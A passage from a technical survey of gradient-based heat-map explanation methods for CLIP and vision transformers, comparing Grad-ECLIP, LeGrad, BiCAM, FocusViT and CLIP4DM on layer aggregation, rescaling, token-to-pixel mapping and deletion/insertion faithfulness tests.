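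If $f$ averages all the tokens, the running-total defence is even weaker, because 196 of the 197 vectors belong to patches. Schaffer and colleagues found that CLIP's object patches are usually less similar to the object's name than background patches are, so an average of mostly patch vectors is an odd substitute for the matching score.

Adding up the layers does not conserve total relevance the way layer-wise relevance propagation does, although the supplement suggests that it does. The 12 provisional scores are different quantities, and clipping discards part of each gradient, so a LeGrad map has no fixed total to divide among the patches.

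### SigLIP and the empty prompt

For SigLIP, which has an attentional pooler instead of a class token, Bousselham and colleagues apply the pooler to each layer's tokens separately. The output for layer $\ell$ is a vector $q^{\ell}$, and its dot product with the text vector is $s^{\ell}$. They differentiate $s^{\ell}$ with respect to the pooler's attention weights instead of the layer's own attention map.

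The pooler has one query, so its attention map has one row per head. There is no class-token column to drop and no choice to make about pooling. In the last layer, $s^{\ell}$ is also the score the model uses. The problem with scoring earlier layers is worse here, because training fitted the pooler's keys and values only to final tokens.

Some background regions stay bright in SigLIP's maps whatever the prompt. This may be because the text vectors of all prompts share a component in one direction. A patch whose value vector points in that direction would have a positive gradient for "basket", "leopard" and any other word.

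The correction described earlier blanks every location where the map for the empty prompt, "a photo of", exceeds 0.8. Every LeGrad map runs from 0 to 1, so the empty prompt's map always exceeds 0.8 somewhere. The correction blanks at least one location in every photo, even if there is no artefact to remove, and a reader can't tell a blanked location from one that didn't matter.

Subtracting the empty prompt's map would remove less, since a patch with much stronger evidence for "basket" than for "a photo of" would stay visible. But subtraction would require a common scale, because each map has already been stretched to the full range.

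### BiCAM: keeping the negative evidence

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) introduced BiCAM, which also adds up separate layer maps but computes each one from the final score. The method takes the gradient of a class score with respect to the class token's attention output, multiplies it by each value vector and by the attention weight, and sums over heads. It does this in the last two-thirds of the layers (eight out of 12) and does not clip negative values.

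BiCAM also softens the attention by dividing the query-key similarities by 2 before the softmax. Like Grad-ECLIP's loosened weight, this reduces the dominance of a few tokens. Unlike the loosened weight, it never forces the lowest patch to zero. BiCAM uses the softened weights only to compute the map and takes the gradients from the unmodified model, so the objection that Cui and Fan raised against Grad-ECLIP does not apply.

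In the three-patch example, the softened weights are 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20:

| Method, one layer and one head | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0 |
| LeGrad | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| BiCAM | 0.26 | 0.56 | −0.10 |

Only BiCAM shows that patch 3 counts against the target. In Su and Luo's example photo of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" reverses the signs. They caution that a negative value means a tiny change in that direction would lower the score, but doesn't prove that the score would rise if the zebra were absent.

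They also checked whether the negative regions fell on the other annotated objects in a photo. The overlap, measured as shared area divided by combined area, was 0.26 on the VOC 2012 dataset and 0.11 on COCO. The positive regions overlapped the target by 0.37 and 0.30, respectively. The negative evidence is noisier, though some of it falls on competing objects.

The amount of softening involves a trade-off between localisation and faithfulness. On VOC 2012, dividing by 2 gave the best overlap with the target, 0.37, compared with 0.21 for dividing by 3 and 0.11 for ordinary attention. Dividing by 3 did best in the patch-removal test, which measures faithfulness, with 0.490 against 0.463. Su and Luo chose 2 for its balance of sharpness and smoothness.

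They also propose using the ratio of positive to negative evidence to detect adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the model. The change in this ratio detected three kinds of attack with an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. But they measure the change from the clean version of the same photo, which someone screening unknown images would not have.

### FocusViT: choosing layers by a test

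*FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) multiplies attention by gradient within each head and sets negative products to zero, as GAE does. It then weights each head by its share of the total gradient magnitude and adds the layer maps. If two heads have equal attention but one has gradients twice as large, that head has four times the influence, because its products and its weight are both doubled.

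The sum runs from layer $m^*$ to the end of the network. To find $m^*$, Ali and colleagues try different starting layers on a validation set and keep the one with the best faithfulness score, such as a deletion or insertion score. They therefore choose the layer by measuring how the model responds instead of judging which map looks right. The choice still depends on how the test removes pixels, and every image has to use the same starting layer.

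Their formula uses the gradient of the loss. Because the loss falls as the score for the correct class rises, clipping the negative values would mostly keep evidence against the class. Elsewhere they describe the gradients as sensitivity to class logits, the raw class scores, so the use of the loss in the formula is probably a slip in notation. They also incorrectly write that LeGrad requires repeated perturbation analysis. LeGrad needs only gradients, and perturbations appear only in its evaluation.

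Both methods were built for image classifiers. Su and Luo tested a standard Vision Transformer and two related designs, DeiT and Swin, while Ali and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-Base classifier on five datasets of flowers, pets, dogs, indoor scenes and mixed objects. Either formula could be applied to CLIP by replacing the class score with $S$. For BiCAM, the user would also have to decide whether to differentiate through the length of the image vector. That choice can change a patch's contribution from positive to negative, and BiCAM's map shows the sign.

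## How many layers to combine

Grad-ECLIP adds up layer contributions, but its image maps are most faithful when it uses only the last layer. LeGrad scores each layer separately and averages the results across all layers. On large CLIP models, its maps improve as more layers are included. BiCAM, tested on an image classifier, does best with either eight or all twelve of the model's layers, depending on the test.

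| Method and encoder | Score it differentiates | Best number of layers, removal tests | Best number of layers, localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP, ViT-B/16, images | final | 1 of 12 | not tested |
| Grad-ECLIP, text encoder | final | 8 of 12 | does not apply |
| LeGrad, ViT-B/16 | one per layer | few | many |
| LeGrad, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 | one per layer | many | many |
| BiCAM, ViT-B/16 classifier | final | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

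### The measurements

Zhao and colleagues varied the number of layers in Grad-ECLIP on MS COCO. They altered photos or captions in the order given by the maps and measured how well CLIP still matched the two. These are the IMD scores (insertion minus deletion, higher is better) for finding the right image from its caption, always counting layers back from the last:

| Layers added | Image maps | Text maps |
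|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | −0.006 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| 4 | −0.044 | 0.025 |
| 6 | not tested | 0.028 |
| 8 | −0.183 | 0.030 |
| 10 | −0.141 | 0.028 |
| 12 | −0.147 | 0.013 |

For text, nearly two thirds of the gain comes from adding the second layer. For images, adding a second layer lowers the score only slightly, but with four layers the score is already below zero, and it is worse with eight than with twelve. The pattern is the same for finding the right caption from the image.

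Zhao and colleagues suggest that the lower image layers hold less semantic information and add noise. That may be true, but the eight-layer map does far worse than the class token's raw attention, which ignores the caption and scores −0.046 on the same task. Noise alone should make a map's pixel ranking more random. A random ranking would also score below zero if the test stops at half the pixels, as it does on ImageNet, because insertion then never shows more than half the photo and deletion never shows less. Without a score for random maps, we can't tell whether the eight-layer map is uninformative or systematically ranks the wrong pixels too high.

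Bousselham and colleagues tested LeGrad on three models from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP. When they blanked out the lowest-ranked regions of ImageNet photos first, ViT-B/16 did best with few layers, while ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 improved with more. They then tested localisation on OpenImagesV7, where annotators had marked points on and off each named object. All three models improved with more layers before levelling off, and the larger models needed more layers to reach that point.

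Su and Luo tested BiCAM on VOC 2012. Their faithfulness score compares removing the lowest-ranked patches first with removing the highest-ranked first:

| Layers added | Overlap with the object | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.209 | 0.457 |
| 8 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| 12 | 0.284 | 0.475 |

### Where the results agree

On CLIP's ViT-B/16, Grad-ECLIP and LeGrad both do best in removal tests when they combine only a few layers. Much of the apparent contradiction between their results comes from comparing Grad-ECLIP's removal tests on a small model with LeGrad's results on larger models or in localisation.

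Extra layers improve localisation scores because of how the tests threshold the maps. LeGrad's and BiCAM's tests both rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and count everything above 0.5 as the object. A map with a few very bright patches therefore covers little of the object, even if those patches mattered most. When BiCAM went from four layers to eight, the share of the object that its maps covered rose from 26% to 59%, while the share of the highlighted area that lay on the object fell from 68% to 61%. The extra layers mostly filled in the object and barely changed faithfulness.

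But the choice of test can't explain how badly Grad-ECLIP's image maps deteriorate as layers are added. Adding layers does much less damage to LeGrad on the same architecture, ViT-B/16. LeGrad's default map averages all 12 layers, more than is best for that model, and still beats GAE in both of Bousselham and colleagues' removal tests. When they removed the lowest-ranked regions first, the area under the accuracy curve was 52.3 for LeGrad and 49.3 for GAE (higher is better). When they removed the highest-ranked regions first, it was 14.0 for LeGrad and 17.7 for GAE (lower is better).

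### Which layers write to the image vector

If the early layers hardly affected the image vector, leaving them out would be an obvious choice. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, measured how much each layer adds to it. They start from the same sum as Grad-ECLIP but keep the MLPs and all the heads:

$$F_I = P(x_{cls}^{0}) + \sum_{\ell} P(m^{\ell}) + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_i^{\ell,h}, \qquad c_i^{\ell,h} = P\big(A_{cls,i}^{\ell,h}\, W_O^{h}\, v_i^{\ell,h}\big)$$

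Here $m^{\ell}$ is what the MLP of layer $\ell$ adds to the class token, $h$ indexes the heads, $W_O^{h}$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to head $h$, and $P$ is the final normalisation and projection. Gandelsman and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation for the normalisation from the complete vector and use them for every term. This makes $P$ linear for a given photo, apart from a constant, so the terms add up to the image vector.

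Each term is a direct effect, the part of the image vector that one layer contributes through the residual connections without passing through later layers. To see which direct effects matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced terms with their averages over the ImageNet validation set and measured how often CLIP still chose the right category. Replacing all the MLP terms at once lowered accuracy only slightly, by about 3.2 percentage points for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 and by less than 2 points for each of the two larger models, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14.

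These results support leaving the MLPs out of the sum, as Grad-ECLIP does. Averaging out the attention terms of every layer except the last four also had little effect on accuracy, but accuracy collapsed when the last four were averaged out too. In another experiment on ViT-L/14, Gandelsman and colleagues kept only those four layers, reduced each head's output to 60 directions that correspond to text descriptions, and averaged out everything else. Accuracy was 72.77%, about 2.5 points below the complete model's.

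The split is straightforward for a standard Vision Transformer, but *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) notes that the split can't be used directly for encoders with other kinds of attention, such as attention within windows of the image.

The weak direct effect of early layers explains only part of Grad-ECLIP's decline. Its image score already drops from 0.027 to −0.044 between two and four layers, and all four have a substantial direct effect in Gandelsman and colleagues' tests. The two groups may have used different weights, since OpenCLIP's models were trained on LAION-2B and Zhao and colleagues appear to have used OpenAI's weights. Still, something other than irrelevant early layers is probably making the four-layer map worse.

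### Direct and indirect effects

A layer with a small direct effect can still matter through the later layers that use its output. When Gandelsman and colleagues replace the direct term of layer 3 with its average, layers 4 to 12 still receive the real output of layer 3. If layer 3 detects the edges that layer 10 needs to recognise a dog, the test attributes the whole effect to layer 10. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave indirect effects to future work.

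The methods differ in which effects they include. Grad-ECLIP and BiCAM differentiate the final score, so their gradient in layer $\ell$ has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_{cls}^{\ell}} = \underbrace{\left(W_O^{\ell}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{cls}^{12}}}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{all routes through MLPs and later attention}}_{\text{indirect}}$$

The indirect part is more complicated in earlier layers, because each layer above adds routes. Gradients are also least reliable in this part for estimating the effect of a large change, such as deleting a patch, because each route passes through further nonlinear steps. This could explain why maps from early layers look noisy even when those layers are essential.

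LeGrad scores each layer separately, so its maps leave out the routes through later layers. In the earlier example, where a later layer turned a texture into evidence for "dog", LeGrad assigned no relevance to the texture patch. Its maps for early layers may therefore be incomplete, but they contain less of this kind of error, so averaging them in should do less harm.

However, the LeGrad preprint, unlike the conference supplement, specifies that each layer's score is defined on the average of all the tokens, not the class token alone. LeGrad's maps therefore include attention from patch to patch, so extra layers might improve localisation by showing which patches belong together, whether or not the class token used them.

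BiCAM shows that differentiating the final score can't be the only problem. It uses the same kind of gradient as Grad-ECLIP and simply adds the layers, yet its faithfulness rises from 0.350 with one layer to 0.475 with twelve. Su and Luo tested a classifier, so CLIP could behave differently, but their result is a reason to examine what else Grad-ECLIP does in each layer.

### Scale, clipping and merged heads

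When a method adds maps without rescaling them, the layer with the largest values dominates. Bousselham and colleagues use this to explain why averaging layers raised Grad-CAM's localisation score on OpenImagesV7 only from 8.7 to 9.5. Rescaling every layer to the same scale isn't necessarily better. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) argue against it for Vision Transformers because it would give noisy early layers as much influence as late ones, and their preliminary measurements supported this.

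Their own method adds up maps from the middle layer onwards. They chose that point by dropping early layers one at a time, which left the first and middle layers as natural starting points. On three image classifiers, adding layers in this way improved several older explanation methods, and starting from the first layer rarely made them much worse. These are again maps of a final class score, added without equalising the layers.

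Grad-ECLIP's loosened attention weights may distort the natural relative scale of the layers. Softmax weights add up to 1 in every layer, but loosened weights have no fixed total. If they average 0.5 over 196 patches in one layer and 0.1 in another, their totals are 98 and about 20. With equal gradients and value vectors, the layer with the larger total would have five times as much influence on the sum, only because its query-key similarities were spread differently. BiCAM also softens the attention, but its weights still add up to 1.

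Clipping could add to the problem. Suppose a background patch gets values of 0.2, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 in four layers. BiCAM keeps the signs, so the values sum to zero. Grad-ECLIP sets negative values to zero in each layer before adding, which gives the patch 0.3. LeGrad also clips but still performs better with more layers on large models, so clipping is at most a contributing cause.

The merged heads are another possible cause. If Zhao and colleagues merged the heads of every layer they added, the four-layer map came from an encoder with four altered layers. Altering layer 9 changes the input to layers 10 to 12, and so changes even the last layer's share of the map. Each step in the experiment would then add a layer to the map and also change the model being explained.

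The text results count against this explanation, though not decisively. According to Cui and Fan, Grad-ECLIP merges the heads in all eight text layers it uses, yet the eight-layer text maps are the most faithful. An altered model can apparently still rank the words better. Merging may still do damage on the image side, where merging the heads in the last layer alone made CLIP prefer the wrong caption in one of their examples.

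It is also unclear why text benefits from more layers. Gandelsman and colleagues studied only the image encoder, so they did not measure which text layers contribute to the text vector. Zhao and colleagues saw no obvious difference between the text maps in their example, which mostly highlighted "dog", "car" and "traffic lights" at every setting.

### Model size and layer profiles

Bousselham and colleagues attribute the gains on ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 to larger models gathering information into the class token over more layers. They cite Gandelsman and colleagues in support, but that evidence fits poorly because the direct effects were concentrated in the last four layers at all three model sizes. Four layers is a third of ViT-B/16, a sixth of ViT-L/14 and an eighth of ViT-H/14. Larger models may well spread their indirect effects over more layers, but that experiment didn't measure them.

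To see where LeGrad's signal comes from, Bousselham and colleagues computed a separate map for every layer on photos from PASCAL VOC and averaged the gradient inside the outline of the named object. They then rescaled the averages so that the strongest layer got 1 and the weakest got 0. They compared three versions of ViT-L/14 that share an architecture and a training objective:

| Training source of ViT-L/14 | Layer with the strongest signal | Other feature |
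|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | last | |
| LAION-400M | last | stronger middle layers |
| MetaCLIP | second to last | |

In most models, the late layers contribute most to the heat map, which helps explain why LeGrad's localisation curves level off as more layers are added. If the early layers have small gradients, adding them to an unscaled average hardly changes the map, so the levelling off doesn't show that the early layers' own maps are good.

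The profiles also vary with the caption. For the class "person", the middle layers had a stronger influence than usual in every model size and set of weights. Bousselham and colleagues suspect that people are so common in the training data that the encoder recognises them early. They didn't test this explanation, which could be done by checking whether other common categories have the same profile.

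These profiles are easy to overinterpret. The rescaling always gives some layer a 0, even if its gradient is only slightly smaller than the others. And because the average covers only the object, a layer with large gradients all over the photo looks as important as one with large gradients only on the object. The profiles do show that two encoders with the same architecture can weight their layers differently, so a layer setting that works for OpenAI's weights may not suit MetaCLIP's.

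### Choosing a setting

Grad-ECLIP's published settings, which use the last layer for images and the last eight for text, are sensible on ViT-B/16. LeGrad uses all layers by default, which suits ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14. On ViT-B/16, using fewer layers with LeGrad ranks the image regions more faithfully but outlines the object less well. Fewer layers are therefore better for finding out what CLIP used, even though the map is patchier.

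For any other encoder, it is safer to compare several layer counts by their insertion and deletion scores on a small set of photos and captions, and to fix the number before looking at the maps of interest. Ali and colleagues build a similar step into FocusViT. The two scores should be reported separately, because Mehri and colleagues found that dropping layers can improve one and worsen the other, which can't be seen from the difference between them alone.

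No published experiment separates the explanations. An experiment that could do so would use one CLIP encoder with its original heads and compare heat maps computed from the final score with those computed from separate layer scores, with and without rescaling each layer's map. For each of the four combinations, it would add layers one at a time and measure faithfulness and localisation on the same photos. Running it on both ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 would show whether model size matters with the same method.

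## From token scores to pixels and words

With ViT-B/16, each of these methods produces 196 scores for the photo, one per patch, and one score for each token in the caption. Readers see only a coloured photo or a shaded sentence made from these scores, and the steps used to make it can change what the scores appear to show.

### Placing the scores on the photo

The class token comes first in the sequence, so the code drops entry 0 and keeps the other 196. These follow the photo's patches from left to right and top to bottom, so the code can reshape them into 14 rows of 14. Counting from 0, patch $k$ is in row $\lfloor k/14 \rfloor$ and column $k \bmod 14$. Patch 44 is in row 3, column 2, because $44 = 3 \times 14 + 2$. Each patch is 16 pixels on a side, so patch 44 covers pixel rows 48–63 and pixel columns 32–47.

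Patch 44 is token 45 in the full sequence, so it's easy to be off by one. If a program drops the last entry instead of the first, every score moves one patch to the right, and scores from the right edge reappear on the left, one row down. The program still runs because 196 scores remain. Forgetting to drop an entry is less dangerous because the program stops. Towhee's code finds the side of the grid by taking the square root of the number of scores and rounding down. This gives 14 for 197 scores too, and 197 values don't fit a 14 × 14 grid.

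Towhee then enlarges the grid to 224 × 224 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest patches' scores. If patch 44 scores 0.2 and its right-hand neighbour scores 0.8, the value rises by 0.0375 per pixel between their centres and passes 0.5 at the border.

All 50,176 pixel values are interpolated from the same 196 numbers, which adds no information, so any detail finer than a patch is an artefact. The method has no data fine enough to trace the dog's back, even if the heat map shows a smooth edge of colour there. Interpolation also affects localisation tests that count every pixel above 0.5 as part of the object. If patch 44's neighbour scores 1.0 instead of 0.8, the 0.5 line moves two pixels into patch 44, even though patch 44 still scores 0.2. Drawing the patches as plain squares is uglier but shows the real resolution.

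A larger input gives a finer grid. At 448 × 448 pixels, ViT-B/16 has 28 × 28 patches. However, CLIP learned its position vectors for a 14 × 14 grid, so the program has to stretch them, and the matching score changes too.

The map still has to go back onto the original photo. CLIP's standard preprocessing shrinks the photo until its shorter side is 224 pixels and cuts out the central square. For a photo 640 pixels wide and 480 high, that square is the middle 480 columns. The 80 columns on each side, a quarter of the photo in total, never reach the encoder. A point $(x, y)$ in the 224-pixel square corresponds to

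$$\left( 80 + \tfrac{480}{224}\,x,\ \ \tfrac{480}{224}\,y \right)$$

in the original, which puts patch 44 at roughly columns 149–183 and rows 103–137.

Zhao and colleagues describe interpolating the map to the original image's height and width. This is correct if the preprocessing squeezed the whole photo into the square. After a central crop, interpolation would draw patch 44 at columns 91–137, which don't overlap its true position. Towhee avoids the problem by colouring the cropped image and showing the original beside it. If the map is drawn on the full photo, the side strips are best left uncoloured, because the colour for zero would suggest that their content doesn't match the caption, when CLIP never received it.

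To make the overlay, Towhee converts each value to one of 256 levels, looks up its colour on a scale from blue to red, adds that colour to the photo and divides the result by its largest value. The photo's brightness affects the colours, so the same score looks paler on snow than on dark fur. Printing the plain map beside the overlay shows the scores without this effect.

### What rescaling hides

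The colour scale needs values between 0 and 1, so programs usually rescale each map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Grad-ECLIP rescales its query-key similarities in the same way.

Here are two invented maps of four patches for the same photo of a dog:

| Patch | "a dog", raw | "a dog", rescaled | "a violin", raw | "a violin", rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
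| 2 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.003 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.5 |

The highest raw score for "a violin" is 3% of the highest for "a dog", but after rescaling both maps have one patch at full strength and one at half. Someone who saw only the violin map might look for a violin in patch 3. A rescaled 0 is also misleading, because patch 1 gets the colour for "unimportant" in the dog map even though its raw score is more than six times the violin map's peak.

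Dividing both maps by the same number, such as the largest raw score in either, would leave the violin map almost blank. Another remedy is to fix the middle of the colour scale at a neutral value. A tutorial for OpenVINO, a toolkit for running trained models, scores random crops of the photo instead of using gradients. It subtracts the neutral value from each crop's similarity to the text and colours positive results red and negative ones blue. Gradient maps that keep their negative values, such as BiCAM's, could use the same scale with zero as the neutral value.

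Even the raw strength of a gradient map doesn't measure how well the caption fits, though. The length of the gradient that enters the image encoder is

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial S}{\partial F_I} \right\rVert = \frac{\sqrt{1 - S^2}}{\lVert F_I \rVert}$$

A photo's $\lVert F_I \rVert$ is the same for every caption. The numerator is 0.94 for a cosine of 0.35, typical of a good match, and 0.99 for a cosine of 0.14. The backward pass therefore starts with a slightly larger gradient for the worse caption. Whether the worse caption's finished map is weaker depends on how that gradient aligns with the value vectors.

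The matching score $S$ should therefore appear next to every map, along with the scores of a few other captions for the same photo, because a cosine of 0.25 means little by itself. Readers also need the raw minimum and maximum of each map to compare two maps. Reproducing a map requires knowing the model and its weights, the layers used, and whether the program clipped negative values or passed the gradient through the normalisation.

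### From the end-of-text token to words

For a caption, Grad-ECLIP uses the same formula with the end-of-text token (eot) in place of the class token:

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_c \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_{eot}[c]}\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic} \Big)$$

The sum now runs over the text encoder's 512 channels, and the loosened weight $\lambda_i$ compares the end-of-text token's query with the key of token $i$.

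The position of the end-of-text token depends on the caption's length. If every word of "a dog is playing with frisbee" is one token, the start token is at position 0, the words are at 1 to 6, and the end-of-text token is at 7. Padding fills the other 69 of the 77 positions. Towhee finds the end-of-text token by looking for the highest token number, because no other token in CLIP's vocabulary has a higher one. The padding comes after it, so the causal mask on later tokens keeps the padding out of the text vector.

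The mask also makes the word map depend on word order. In "a red car", "red" can't attend to "car", so the two ideas can first combine at "car", whereas in "a car that is red" they can first combine at "red". The map may therefore assign more relevance to the noun in one caption and to the adjective in the other, even though the captions mean the same thing. A full stop at the end can attend to the entire sentence, so a strongly shaded full stop is not necessarily a mistake.

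The start token can attend only to itself, so in each layer its vector is the same for every caption and contains no information about any of them. Yet it receives most of the attention. Lee and Choi (2026) measured this in *CLIP Tricks You* with requests such as "Please segment the player wearing green cleats". In the last layer, the end-of-text token gave 0.68 of its attention to the start token, 0.15 to the words of the instruction and 0.14 to the words describing the object.

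Lee and Choi conclude that this concentration makes it harder for the end-of-text token to capture the meaning of the text, but the attention weights alone don't establish that. The start token's value vector is the same for every caption, so attending to it only adds more or less of the same vector. The words can still account for most of the difference between two captions, even if they receive a small share of the attention.

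A word map should leave out the start token before rescaling, since that token's score can't be assigned to any word. If the start token has the highest score, it sets the top of the scale and all the words look pale. The loosened weights should also be rescaled without it. Cui and Fan's listing of Grad-ECLIP removes the first token's key, which is the class token's for an image and would be the start token's for a caption, before stretching the similarities to run from 0 to 1. If the start token has a similarity of 10 and three words have 4, 3 and 2, the words get weights of 0.25, 0.125 and 0 with the start token included, and 1, 0.5 and 0 without it. The ratio between the words is the same, but including the start token would shrink the words' weights by a different factor in each layer, which matters when a method adds up several text layers.

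### Joining word pieces

CLIP's tokenizer splits rare words into pieces, and each piece gets its own score. Suppose that in "a labradoodle somersaulting after a frisbee" it splits the first noun into three pieces and the verb into two, with these invented scores:

| Word | Scores of its pieces | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| labradoodle | 0.30, 0.25, 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.30 |
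| somersaulting | 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 | **0.45** |
| frisbee | 0.35 | 0.35 | **0.35** | 0.35 |

Each rule ranks a different word first. The sum suits methods that multiply the gradient by the attention, because their token scores estimate contributions, which can be added together. However, it tends to favour words with many pieces. For a map of the gradient alone, the mean is a better choice than the sum because each score is a rate per unit of attention. But the mean can hide an important piece by averaging its score with those of unimportant ones. Because of the mask, only the last piece of "labradoodle" can draw on the whole word, so the earlier pieces may score low because they are ambiguous. The maximum uses only the highest-scoring piece.

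Towhee's code doesn't join the tokens of a word. It decodes each token separately and shades it by its own score, so a reader who takes the word with the darkest token as the most important is in effect ranking words by their maximum token score. Zhao and colleagues write that they map token scores back to the original word positions, but they don't give a rule for words with several tokens.

### Why the two maps are separate

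One matching score produces both maps, but they answer different questions. For small changes to the photo and the caption,

$$\Delta S \approx \frac{\partial S}{\partial F_I} \cdot \Delta F_I + \frac{\partial S}{\partial F_T} \cdot \Delta F_T$$

The image map distributes the first term over the patches while holding the text vector fixed, and the word map distributes the second term over the tokens while holding the image vector fixed. The photo affects the word map only through the image vector, so two photos with the same image vector give the same word map, even if the dog is on the left in one and on the right in the other.

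The approximation also leaves out any effect that depends on both changes at once. Suppose blanking out the dog lowers the score by 0.08 and deleting the word "dog" lowers it by 0.07. Doing both may not lower it by 0.15, because the dog's patches may matter less once the caption no longer mentions a dog. Neither map captures this joint effect, so a bright dog in the image and a dark-shaded "dog" in the caption don't by themselves show that CLIP matched them.

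### CLIP4DM: finding the words that do not fit

Clipping hides the words that lower the score, so a clipped word map can't reveal a mistake in a caption. In *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, Nam, Im and colleagues (2025) introduced CLIP4DM ("CLIP for dense misalignment"), which removes the clipping from GAE and uses the negative scores to find words that don't match the image.

As in GAE, they multiply each attention weight by its gradient and average over the heads. They then average the last three layers of the text encoder instead of multiplying layers together, because a product of two negative values is positive and would turn evidence against a word into evidence for it. They read the end-of-text token's row and average the pieces of each word. If $r_i$ is the resulting score of token $i$, and word $j$ consists of the tokens in $T_j$, the rule is

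$$w_j = \frac{1}{|T_j|} \sum_{i \in T_j} r_i, \qquad \text{flag word } j \text{ if } w_j < \epsilon$$

The usual threshold $\epsilon$ is −0.00005. Before scoring, they put "A photo depicts" in front of the caption.

The code release, NAVER AI's *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2025), includes a test with the caption "a cup of coke". The word "cup" scores 0.00021, "of" scores 0.00006, and "coke" scores −0.00044. Only "coke" is flagged, because the score for "a", −0.00004, is negative but just above the threshold.

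Nam and colleagues differentiate the full cosine, including the division by the text vector's length. A word can therefore score below zero merely because it fits the photo less well than the rest of the caption, like part $b$ in the earlier two-part example. A negative score doesn't necessarily mean that what the word names is missing from the photo.

Nam and colleagues compared CLIP4DM with ALOHa, which combines an object detector, a language model and human-written reference captions for the same images. FOIL and nocaps-FOIL contain captions with one object swapped for a similar one. HAT consists of 400 captions by image-captioning models, in which people marked the errors. Rich-HF has 955 images generated from users' prompts, and annotators marked the words that the image did not show.

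| Benchmark and measure | ALOHa | CLIP4DM, ViT-B/32 | CLIP4DM, ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL, wrong word found | 40.0% | 73.2% | 83.6% |
| nocaps-FOIL, wrong word found | 45.2% | 60.3% | 71.6% |
| HAT, a wrong phrase found | 20.3% | 19.3% | 34.8% |
| Rich-HF, F1 score | 0.344 | 0.398 | 0.427 |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged words that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong words that the method flags. On a fifth benchmark, SeeTRUE-Feedback, the larger model scored 0.660. The best general vision-language model without special training scored 0.560, and one trained on the task scored 0.785. With ViT-H/14, CLIP4DM processed about seven captions per second on nocaps-FOIL, 44 times as many as ALOHa.

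These are strong results for a method that doesn't train CLIP any further, but Nam and colleagues did use labelled examples, from Rich-HF's development set and part of FOIL's training set, to choose the layers and threshold. The Rich-HF results in the table use a threshold of −0.00001, at which ViT-H/14 found 51.6% of the wrong words (recall), but only 36.5% of the words it flagged were wrong (precision). At the usual threshold of −0.00005, precision rose to 48.7% and recall fell to 23.1%.

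To judge whole captions, Nam and colleagues add up the scores of the flagged words and multiply the sum by $1 - S$, calling the result F-CLIPScore. Every caption without a flagged word gets zero, however low its matching score. With ViT-H/14, F-CLIPScore separated correct from incorrect nocaps-FOIL captions better than the matching score alone, with an average precision of 0.794 against 0.722. With ViT-B/32, there was no gain (0.690 against 0.692).

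In their comparison of scoring rules on nocaps-FOIL, multiplying the gradient by the attention found the wrong word in 71.6% of captions, while the gradient alone found it in only 42.3%. LeGrad's argument for using the gradient alone concerned background patches in images, and it doesn't seem to apply to this task.

They also tried deleting each word in turn and choosing the one whose removal raised the score most. This measures the effect on CLIP's score directly, yet it found the word people had marked as wrong in only 56.6% of captions. Deleting a word also disrupts the sentence, so the measurement is imperfect, but the marked word is evidently not always the one that lowers the score most. These benchmarks therefore test whether CLIP4DM finds human-marked errors, which is closer to localisation than to faithfulness.

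Some kinds of error rarely produce a negative score. On Rich-HF, recall was 33.7% for common nouns, 18.7% for adjectives and 7.6% for numbers. Nam and colleagues connect this pattern to known weaknesses of CLIP, and also found that the method missed small objects and backgrounds. The method's failure to flag "two" in a caption about two dogs is therefore very little evidence that the photo shows two dogs.

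## Testing whether the maps are right

Faithfulness tests change parts of the photo or caption in the order a heat map ranks them and measure how CLIP's output responds, which benchmarks of marked words and outlined objects do not do.

### Deletion, insertion and IMD

If a map is faithful, average accuracy is low under deletion, which removes the pixels the map ranks highest first, and high under insertion, which starts from a blank image and adds those pixels first. IMD is the insertion average minus the deletion average.

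Zhao and colleagues change a 224 × 224 photo in 100 steps. Each step changes 251 pixels, about the area of one patch, so the test stops when half of the photo has changed.

Here is an invented test with only five steps, for a good map and for one that ranks the pixels at random:

| Pixels changed | Good map, deletion | Good map, insertion | Random map, deletion | Random map, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
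| 10% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

The good map has an IMD of 0.10 and the random map has an IMD of −0.34, so an IMD of zero is much better than chance in a test that stops at half the photo.

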